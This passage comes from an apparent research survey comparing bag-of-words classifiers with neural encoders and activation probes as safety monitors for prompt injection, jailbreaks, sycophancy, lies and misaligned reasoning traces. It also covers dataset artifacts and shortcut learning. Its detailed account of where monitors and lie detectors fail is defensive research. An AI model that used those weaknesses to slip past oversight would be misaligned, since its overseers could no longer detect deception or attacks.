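Akinrele and Gowda also tried to capture the structure of an attack with hand-written rules. The rules add points for attempts to override instructions, imitate system messages or evade filters, and subtract points if the prompt seems to discuss such attacks. Combining this score with RoBERTa's output raised recall at an FPR of 1% on the HarmBench test from 0.44 to 0.46, but lowered macro-F1 on the hard negatives from 0.64 to 0.61.

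*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared a different lexical model, a random forest, with three networks (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2). The forest is nonlinear, but its only features are single words and punctuation marks. All four models were trained on the same 18 collections, so this part of the comparison was fair. On held-out prompts from those collections, the forest had an F1 of 0.76 and the networks had between 0.92 and 0.97. The next table gives results on nine other collections, which contain 10,327 harmless prompts and 376 attacks.

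| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on words | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.951 |
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.945 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.969 |
| DeBERTa | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.976 |

The forest missed most of the attacks, but these figures imply that it flagged only about two of the 10,327 harmless prompts, compared with about 300 for DeBERTa. Much of the difference in recall therefore comes from their thresholds. DeBERTa has the highest AUC, but the forest's is slightly higher than BERT's, so a lower threshold would have made the forest more competitive. The harmless prompts were mostly ordinary questions and instructions, so the forest's low FPR doesn't show that it would rarely flag harmless discussions of security.

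The forest's F1 on the new collections was also higher than Llama Guard 2's (0.47) and about the same as Granite Guardian's (0.56). Zizzo and colleagues did not train these two guard models, the second of which is IBM's. They suggest that simple classifiers may compare so well with guard models either because the public collections represent the variety of attacks well enough for a simple classifier to be sufficient, or because the collections are too narrow to reveal a larger model's advantage. MoJE's failure on new collections, where Llama Guard did well, favours the second explanation.

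### Screening answers instead of prompts

A monitor can also read a model's answer and judge whether a jailbreak worked. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features to do this for several small language models. The classifier's AUC was 0.70 on answers from distilgpt2 and 0.67 on answers from a Gemma model. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how rare harmful answers are, was only 0.18 for distilgpt2 and 0.05 for Gemma. A random ranking would score about 0.02 on the Gemma answers, because about 2% of them counted as successful jailbreaks.

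The detector had mainly learned to recognise instructional style. Phrases such as "start by", "here are" and "you should" counted strongly towards "jailbreak", and none of the fifty strongest features named a harm. Refusal phrases and words typical of essays, such as "therefore" and "references", counted against it. As a result, the detector flagged a polite refusal that went on to list sources of help, and it could miss harmful answers written as a story or description. Of the successful jailbreaks checked, only three of 16 for distilgpt2 and one of four for Gemma contained any of four typical instructional phrases.

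Luo and Gowda used automatic rules to label answers as successful jailbreaks, and one rule checked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the detector may have learned part of the labelling rules. They did not train a neural network on the same answers, so the study does not show whether one would have done better. Their only other detector, which checked for inconsistencies between several answers to the same prompt, caught more jailbreaks but raised many more false alarms.

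### Cost and speed

A word counter needs little memory. MoJE's vocabulary has 30,298 entries, so a logistic regression with one eight-byte weight per entry would take about a quarter of a megabyte. The BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 classifiers that Zizzo and colleagues tested need between 371 and 548 megabytes, and Vicuna-13B, a language model they used as a judge, needs 26 gigabytes. Some defences also add calls to a language model. NeMo Guardrails adds one per prompt, and SmoothLLM, which checks several altered copies of each prompt, can add ten.

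Word counters can also process a prompt of any length in one pass. Encoders have a maximum input length, which Shire and Kim set at 256 tokens for DistilBERT and 512 for DeBERTa, so an operator has to truncate or split longer prompts. When a word counter flags a prompt, the operator can also see which words were responsible.

Using word counts instead of a small encoder may not save enough to matter, though. Akinrele and Gowda could rerun their experiments on a laptop in about 40 minutes once the data and models were cached. The case for word counts is stronger when the alternative is running a large language model on every prompt.

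Published timings are scarce. Cornacchia and colleagues say that MoJE is faster than its rivals but give no table of times. Rao and colleagues report an average of 47 seconds per prompt for a pipeline with the SVM and 450 seconds for one with ShieldGemma. However, a pipeline with neither took 30 seconds, so the saving came from leaving out ShieldGemma. They don't report the SVM's own running time, and they timed the pipelines only on attacks, which an early filter can often block before the slower stages run. Most real prompts are harmless and would go through every stage.

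How much a word counter saves therefore depends on how an operator combines it with a slower model. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are attacks and the word counter performs as it did on the held-out prompts of PIDS-Bench, with a recall of about 98% and an FPR of 5.1%. If it blocks every prompt it flags and passes the rest to the slower model, that model still has to process about 9,400 prompts. The word counter also blocks about 510 harmless prompts without a second check.

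If the slower model instead reads only the prompts that the word counter flags, it reads about 600. This cuts its work by 94% and lets it correct false alarms, including those about security. But it never receives the attacks that the word counter misses, which are about 2% of familiar attacks and would be 93% to 100% of those in the new collections on which MoJE failed. An operator who uses this arrangement needs another way to discover new kinds of attack, such as having the slower model read a random sample of the unflagged prompts.

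A word counter used alone also misses new attacks, and nothing corrects its false alarms. Those false alarms might be tolerable for a recipe assistant whose users seldom mention system prompts, but a company that sells tools to programmers or security staff would block many questions its customers need to ask.

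## Do probes on a model's activations add anything beyond the words?

Running a language model already computes its activations for every prompt, so a linear probe requires little more computation than one weighted sum. Because activations depend on context, those for "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" should differ from those in "How can I kill a person?", and a probe could use the difference. But if the harmful training examples also have a distinctive vocabulary or style, the probe can score just as well by detecting those words or that style.

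### Near-perfect probes that miss new attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVM probes on the activations of each prompt's last token in the model's last layer. For each probe, they used one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, with at most 500 from each. On a held-out fifth of the same prompts, the probes were always more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers trained and tested on the same splits, using counts of single words and word pairs, were between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

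In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. Across seven models, no probe caught more than 43.4% of the requests in HarmBench or AdvBench, and 23 of the 28 results were below 30%. The table shows the share of prompts flagged for the largest model in each family.

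| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
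| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

The form of the prompts might explain these results. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe can separate Alpaca from ForbiddenQuestions by distinguishing commands from questions. Such a probe would classify harmful commands as harmless and flag some of Dolly, which contains many ordinary questions. A badly chosen threshold can't explain all of the results, because several probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

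### Replacing the bomb with bread

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original collections still flagged between 63% and 92% of the edited prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the data.

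The paper is confusing about how well the probes perform on edited prompts. It gives accuracies of 8% to 37%, which the main text treats as a collapse in performance, but according to the table's caption, the probes maintain high accuracy on the same prompts. Elsewhere, the text describes a drop on these prompts as expected from a classifier that understands harm. The figures fit the argument only if "harmless" counts as the correct answer, so that low accuracy means many false alarms.

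The next experiment supports that reading. When GPT-4o reworded the edited prompts but kept their harmless meaning, most of the false alarms disappeared.

| Model | Original source | Edited prompts flagged | Edited and reworded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
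| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The edit had removed the dangerous words, so the probes were also responding to the way people phrase harmful requests in these collections. But they responded to dangerous words too, with false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words.

The editing test probably exaggerates the problem. MaliciousInstruct, one of the collections, has 100 prompts, so accuracy on a held-out fifth (20 prompts) could only be a multiple of 5%. The published accuracies include 11% and 37%, which suggests that the researchers tested edited versions of the whole collection. Most of the edited prompts would then differ by only a few words from prompts that the probe had learned to flag.

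The rewording test also lacks a control, because Wang and colleagues did not reword the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes had classified those reworded prompts as harmless too, the drop in false alarms would show only that the probes classify unfamiliar phrasing as harmless.

### Is the probe at fault, or its training data?

Wang and colleagues infer from the success of naive Bayes that the probes may rely on similar surface patterns, but similar scores are weak evidence of that. On a test where almost any method exceeds 95%, a classifier that used meaning would score about the same as one that used style. The scores also weren't always similar, since the probe was at least 14 points ahead where naive Bayes scored 84%. The paper gives naive Bayes results only for familiar sources, so it does not show whether naive Bayes would have failed in the same way on the new prompts.

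Probes on a model's first layer, where the network has barely begun to combine information from different words, scored 94% to 98% on familiar sources. Separating these collections evidently required very little understanding of context.

The models could recognise the harmful requests that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 99% of AdvBench and 96% of HarmBench, with almost no false alarms on Alpaca or Dolly. The models may have seen these well-known collections in training, but even then, they could compute an answer that the probes on their activations did not find.

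The researchers conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, because logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the edited prompts. But all of these classifiers had the same kind of training data, with one harmful and one harmless source, so nothing in training favours learning harmfulness over any other difference between the sources. The experiment shows that changing the classifier does not help, but it does not test whether better data would.

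Probes trained on broader data seem to work better. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) used about 69,000 training prompts from WildGuardMix, a large collection with many adversarial prompts. Linear probes on four models had F1 scores between 83% and 88% on its official test set. These scores are well below the 95% to 98% the probes reached on a random part of the training collection, but far above the near-total failures in the table above. More complex probes that multiply activations gained at most about 1.5 points, so a linear probe seems to capture most of what a small classifier can extract. Oldfield and colleagues did not include a word counter, so their results don't show how much of this performance came from vocabulary.

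### Tests that control for vocabulary

A fairer way to measure what a probe adds is to train it and a word counter on the same prompts, then test both on prompts whose words reveal less about whether they are harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) did this with XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided its 450 prompts into eight groups by type, trained both classifiers on seven, and tested them on the eighth, so neither could rely on alarming words from its training prompts.

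Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. The last column of the table shows how many of the harmless prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best word or character counter | 0.728 | 0.640 | |
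| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe beat the word-count classifier in all eight groups, so the probes did more than count words. But their advantage may come more from pretraining than from using context. The word-count classifier was trained on only about 400 examples and gave no weight to words that weren't in them. "Person" and "process" have different meanings even in isolation, so a classifier that used pretrained word vectors might separate many of the pairs without using the rest of the sentence.

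On OR-Bench the margin shrank to as little as 0.03. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Thresholds also transferred badly. One that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the apparent mistakes may be debatable.

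Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested whether a probe trained on one language model can work on another. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B, ran it and a second model on the same unlabelled texts, and fitted a linear map from the second model's activations to the parts of Qwen's activations that the probes use. To check whether the tasks required activations, they compared the transferred probes with logistic regression on TF-IDF features, first on standard test sets and then on two harder versions.

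The "cue words removed" test excludes every text that contains any of the 50 words that best predicted the label. The "matched" test uses equal numbers of positive and negative texts with similar vocabulary. The table gives AUCs for probes transferred to Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Standard: TF-IDF | Standard: probe | Cue words removed: TF-IDF | Cue words removed: probe | Matched: TF-IDF | Matched: probe |
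|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.751 | 0.969 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.934 | – | – | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Harmful content (moderation data) | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.784 | 0.907 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.702 | 0.944 | 0.831 | 0.969 |

Whether probes add anything beyond the words depends on the task. For sentiment, where word order and negation matter, the probe did far better than TF-IDF on every test. For toxicity, matching the vocabulary lowered TF-IDF's score by 20 points and the probe's by 10. For jailbreaking, TF-IDF was better even with matched vocabulary, which lowered both scores by about 15 points. Transfer isn't the main reason for this lead, because the original probe on Qwen2.5-7B also scored slightly below TF-IDF on the standard jailbreaking test, with an AUC of 0.974.

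The jailbreaking row has gaps because removing texts with any of the 50 cue words removed every jailbreak. Lee and Kondor take this as a sign that jailbreaking in this dataset is largely a matter of vocabulary. Length may also contribute, since jailbreak prompts tend to be long and a long text is more likely to contain at least one word from any list.

The cue-word test is also harder for TF-IDF than for the probe by design, because Lee and Kondor chose the words that TF-IDF relied on most and did not remove the texts that were easiest for the probe. The test is good evidence that TF-IDF depends on a small vocabulary, but it is not a fair comparison of the two methods' robustness.

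Lee and Kondor also emphasise that the transferred probe needs no labels for the new model, whereas a TF-IDF classifier trained on 25 labelled texts had an AUC of only 0.668 on toxicity. This comparison favours the probe too much, because the original probe learned from labelled texts, and an operator who has those labels could train a TF-IDF classifier on them too. The operator could also keep using that classifier unchanged after replacing the language model, since it doesn't use the model's activations.

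### Sycophancy and reasoning traces

Monitors can also check a model's own output for dishonesty or bad intent, including sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In a control experiment, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with a logistic regression classifier trained on TF-IDF features of the response text. For Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier had AUCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUCs were 0.88 and 0.84, or 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe.

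Sycophantic responses from these models apparently have recognisable wording. The probe's small lead may come from the user's message rather than from anything hidden in the model. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user believes, and the activations for a response also reflect the user's message, which the word counter was not given.

A small experiment on reasoning traces had the opposite result, with very little signal in the words. A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by monitoring it. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor* describes a test on a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

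The author gave the model 1,000 legal and 1,000 security prompts, collected six responses to each, and used the original Qwen3-32B to judge whether the answers were misaligned. The author kept only the prompts that had produced both aligned and misaligned answers. Classifiers then predicted from the reasoning trace alone whether the answer would be misaligned.

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF on words and word pairs | 0.591 |
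| ModernBERT-large, a recent encoder | 0.599 |
| Topic-only control | 0.569 |
| ModernBERT trained to add to the word counter | 0.501 |

For the control, the author shuffled the labels among responses to the same prompt. This preserves each prompt's share of misaligned answers but breaks the link between each trace and its answer, so a classifier can beat chance only by recognising topics that often lead to misaligned answers. Most of the small signal in the traces came from topic. Beyond what topic explained, the word counter gained 0.022 and ModernBERT gained 0.030.

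In the last row, the author combined ModernBERT's output with that of a fixed word counter during training, so that ModernBERT would learn only what the word counter had missed. This ModernBERT scored at chance by itself. It scored below the topic control, presumably because the word counter had already accounted for topic.

A more capable reader might find a signal of misalignment in these traces that the two classifiers missed, so the author's conclusion that the traces contain no hidden signal is too strong. The labels also depend on a single judge, and the experiment covers one fine-tuned model. Nobody trained a probe on the model's activations, so we don't know whether the activations would have predicted the answers better than the text did.

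### Lie detectors that track something else

Researchers have trained many probes to detect when a language model states something it "believes" to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) found that many of these probes track properties that merely correlate with truth in their training data, such as whether the answer follows the user's instructions.

To separate the two, the researchers paired simple questions with a formatting rule. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then gave the model either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' false answers with true answers from the default assistant. In one version, each answer appeared after the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed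 the label. In the other, both answers appeared after the character's prompt.

The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for several of the earlier probes and the researchers' own. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| Training data | Characters, original prompts | Characters, same prompt | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
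| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Simple statements plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the formatting test, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round on another test. A bag-of-words model could not easily capture whether an answer obeys an instruction, so these probes did detect something beyond the words. But it was the wrong property, and comparing the probes with a bag-of-words model would not have revealed the mistake.

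The new probe is also linear, and its training data closely resembles that of the first probe in the table. The new data adds a third subject area and, more importantly, questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so answering truthfully no longer always means obeying the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove this confound. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is better evidence that the change in data helped. Other confounds probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt.

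Two researchers at EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, had similar trouble when they ran five linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one.

Detectors made by fine-tuning a language model can also fail to generalise. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to recognise the models' own lies. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on a false claim of inability involving text-based pictures also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted these results better than the researchers'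 categories of lying did.

Training on more kinds of lies did not help, which casts doubt on the idea that broader data is the remedy. The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues succeeded with a few simple formats because some of them broke a specific link between truth and obedience. Adding more datasets may do little if they all share the same confound, or if each has its own that a detector can learn separately. The labels were also a problem, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies of Hopkins and colleagues.

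### Probes compared with prompted models

Probes can beat simply prompting a language model for a verdict. An activation-based classifier that used labelled examples narrowly beat GPT-4o in the Chinese hate speech comparison described earlier.

Probes also won some comparisons in the contest that EleutherAI entered. One baseline was a nine-billion-parameter language model that read each transcript and judged whether it contained a lie. On the easier of the two validation sets, this judge had an AUC of 0.964 for transcripts from a Qwen model, and the best baseline probe had 0.989. On the harder set, the judge was close to chance, with AUCs of 0.526 for Qwen and 0.530 for Gemma, while the best baseline probes had 0.617 and 0.705.

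These wins were not reliable. The type of probe that scored 0.989 for Qwen scored 0.479 for a Nemotron model on the same validation set, where the judge scored 0.970. EleutherAI also improved the judge a great deal by prompting it to answer the question itself and list the factual claims in the suspect model's reply before deciding whether the reply was deceptive. On the harder set, this raised its AUC to between 0.859 and 0.923, depending on the suspect model, without access to activations.

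Adding internal signals to the improved judge raised the average AUC over both sets from 0.926 to 0.945. The main addition was the suspect model's preference between "yes" and "no" when asked whether its reply was honest. EleutherAI used a linear probe only for transcripts that involved software tools and contained no factual claims the judge could check.

Another EleutherAI experiment shows that a monitor can use more than the words of a reply without access to the model's activations. The researchers selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." A word counter that read only the replies would perform at chance, but three language models used as judges distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether one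 judge could answer the question correctly was an even better predictor, with an AUC of about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to be able to answer the same questions. This method would fail on questions that the suspect model could answer but the judge could not, which is where a reliable probe would be most useful.

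## How do datasets let words give away the label?

Several of the lie detectors had learned to recognise whether an answer followed instructions, because that was enough to separate true answers from false ones in their training data. Much of the theory about such mistakes comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

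### Answering without the first sentence

Crowd workers created SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Each worker received a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, the nearly bag-of-words classifier from the spam comparison, to label the workers' sentences without the captions. A classifier should have to guess without the caption, and always choosing the most common label is right 34.3% of the time, but fastText was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time.

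The workers had relied on a few habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described somebody as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also pointed to a contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. To write a sentence that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and a particular place with "outdoors". They may have gotten the idea from the example in their instructions, which did the same. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts.

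Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). It did no better than guessing the most common label on the remaining four datasets, so such clues are common but not inevitable. On SNLI, the network scored 69.0%, only two points more than fastText, so counting words and word pairs was enough to pick up most of the clues to the label in the second sentence.

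A word counter can serve the same purpose for safety data. It ignores most word order and context, much as these baselines ignored the first sentence, so its score shows how much of a test a model can pass without that information. A stronger model may still pass the test in a different way. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which fastText had classified correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three neural models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Artifacts had inflated its overall score of 86.5%, but it still did far better than guessing on the hard part, so it was also using the first sentences.

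### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could tell them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance on test pictures where location no longer indicated the label.

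All three rules score equally well on test pictures with the original arrangement, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule a model has learned. Likewise, an in-distribution test cannot show which rule a safety monitor has learned. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because they usually have the same biases.

One of their examples closely resembles what can happen with safety benchmarks. A model for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

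### When a word is real evidence

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that if a task requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if, with two labels, each label has a probability of 0.5 given any single word. For example, "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences.

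They also show how easily real data departs from this ideal. Suppose "ignore" is equally common in attacks and harmless prompts, but the person collecting the data discards a share r of the harmless prompts that contain it, perhaps because they look suspicious. For each attack with the word that stays in the dataset, only 1 − r harmless prompts with the word stay in, so

P(attack | "ignore") = 1 / (2 − r)

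If r is 0.2, about 55.6% of the remaining prompts with "ignore" are attacks. To test whether such a share differs from one half by more than chance, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of prompts that contain the word. At 55.6%, z is 1.1 for 100 prompts, which could easily be chance, and 11 for 10,000 prompts, which could not. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the artifact easier to learn.

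Neural networks learn such weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned encoder single words from SNLI. The encoder's probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the words most strongly tied to that label by their test than for weakly tied words. Many of the strongly tied words were common ones such as "for", "to" and "there".

For safety monitors, the obvious objection is that some words are real evidence. A prompt written to override a model's instructions usually has to mention setting them aside, and slurs are far more common in hateful posts than in others. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Most operators of safety monitors have a similar goal.

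Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that individual words will correlate with labels except in very rare circumstances, so a correlation alone cannot show that a word is a problem. Deciding which correlations are likely to break takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as negation in language inference. Removing a necessary feature from a model's representation significantly hurt the model's performance. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly concludes that balancing a dataset so that words no longer predict labels leaves spurious correlations in place if done too little and discards meaningful signal if done too much.

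The word counter in PIDS-Bench put large weights on "disregard", the kind of word many attacks need, and also on "and", which has nothing to do with attacking a model. A word unrelated to the task can still be useful to an operator if its correlation with the label in the training data also holds in the traffic the monitor will screen. "Lisp", for example, has nothing to do with spam, but it was an excellent sign of legitimate mail in Graham's own inbox. Even a word related to the task is unreliable if its correlation doesn't hold in that traffic.

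### How clues get into safety data

Researchers often take harmful and harmless texts from different sources, as in the spam and malware collections. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains a prompt filter on 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. The harmful test prompts come from three other collections, but the harmless ones again come from AlpacaEval. A classifier that recognised AlpacaEval's style and flagged everything else would do well on this test. *SafeThinker* (2026) likewise trains its classifier on 6,000 harmless prompts from two general collections and 4,950 harmful ones from a third collection.

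Matching the topics of the two sources does not solve this. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) took seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots, deleted telltale markers such as name placeholders, and hid the chatbots' replies. A linear probe on a language model's activations still identified the collection from the user's messages 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Suh and Chang also selected conversations from pairs of collections so that topics, purposes, types of follow-up, message lengths and numbers of turns matched. This lowered accuracy by only three to six points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

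Adding the chatbots' replies to the probe's input raised its accuracy on a set of three collections from 72.5% to 94.2%. Some of the increase may come from having more text, but language models also have recognisable styles. If one model writes all the attacks in a dataset and other authors write the harmless texts, a classifier can succeed by recognising that model's style. This applies to the specialised domains of PIDS-Bench, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks.

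Templates have a similar effect. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built most of a dataset of 5,441 prompts by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents and inserting an instruction. Akhi tried to avoid two obvious clues. Both malicious and harmless instructions appear inside the quoted document and after it, so a rule based only on position is right 54.4% of the time. Harmless prompts also use words like "ignore", for example in a question about ignoring whitespace in code. Even so, a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 100% on a random tenth of the training prompts that Akhi held back, and 70.1% of those shared their first 50 characters with a prompt still used for training. On a separate test set, in which most of the attacks were of types absent from training, it scored 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for calling every prompt malicious.

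Near-copies are a problem even without deliberate templates. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks that all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string added at the end. A random split puts that request in both the training and the test data, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) groups all the variants of a prompt and holds out whole groups.

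*Chasing Shadows* (2025) found that test data had leaked into training in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language-model security. In an experiment on detecting vulnerable code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

Deleting exact copies of training examples from a test set is not enough, as Liu found with PIGuard, the detector trained on many BIPIA inputs. When Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks absent from its training data, its recall at a 1% FPR fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%. These attacks came from the same generator as the ones in the training data and sat in the same kinds of email, table and code. PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in product names returned by a shopping tool, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions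 it had been trained on and 55.8% of the rest. PIGuard therefore benefited greatly when attacks resembled its training data in form, but not from having seen the exact words in another setting.

Harmless examples can also be too easy to tell from attacks. If they are all questions about cooking and history, almost none will contain "ignore" or "system prompt", and those words will look like near-certain proof of an attack. The words are real evidence, but weaker than they appear in the dataset. This may partly explain the over-defense of the models trained on PIDS-Bench.

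### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much scores depend on test data coming from sources seen in training. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and instructions. The main classifier is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B rather than on word counts.

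In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where each fold contains samples from every dataset, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which trains a new probe on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. Fomin merged two datasets of password attacks, which left 17 datasets, and held out each in turn. The AUC over all the predictions was 0.912. For three other language models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

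Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison between new samples from a familiar source and samples from a new source. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
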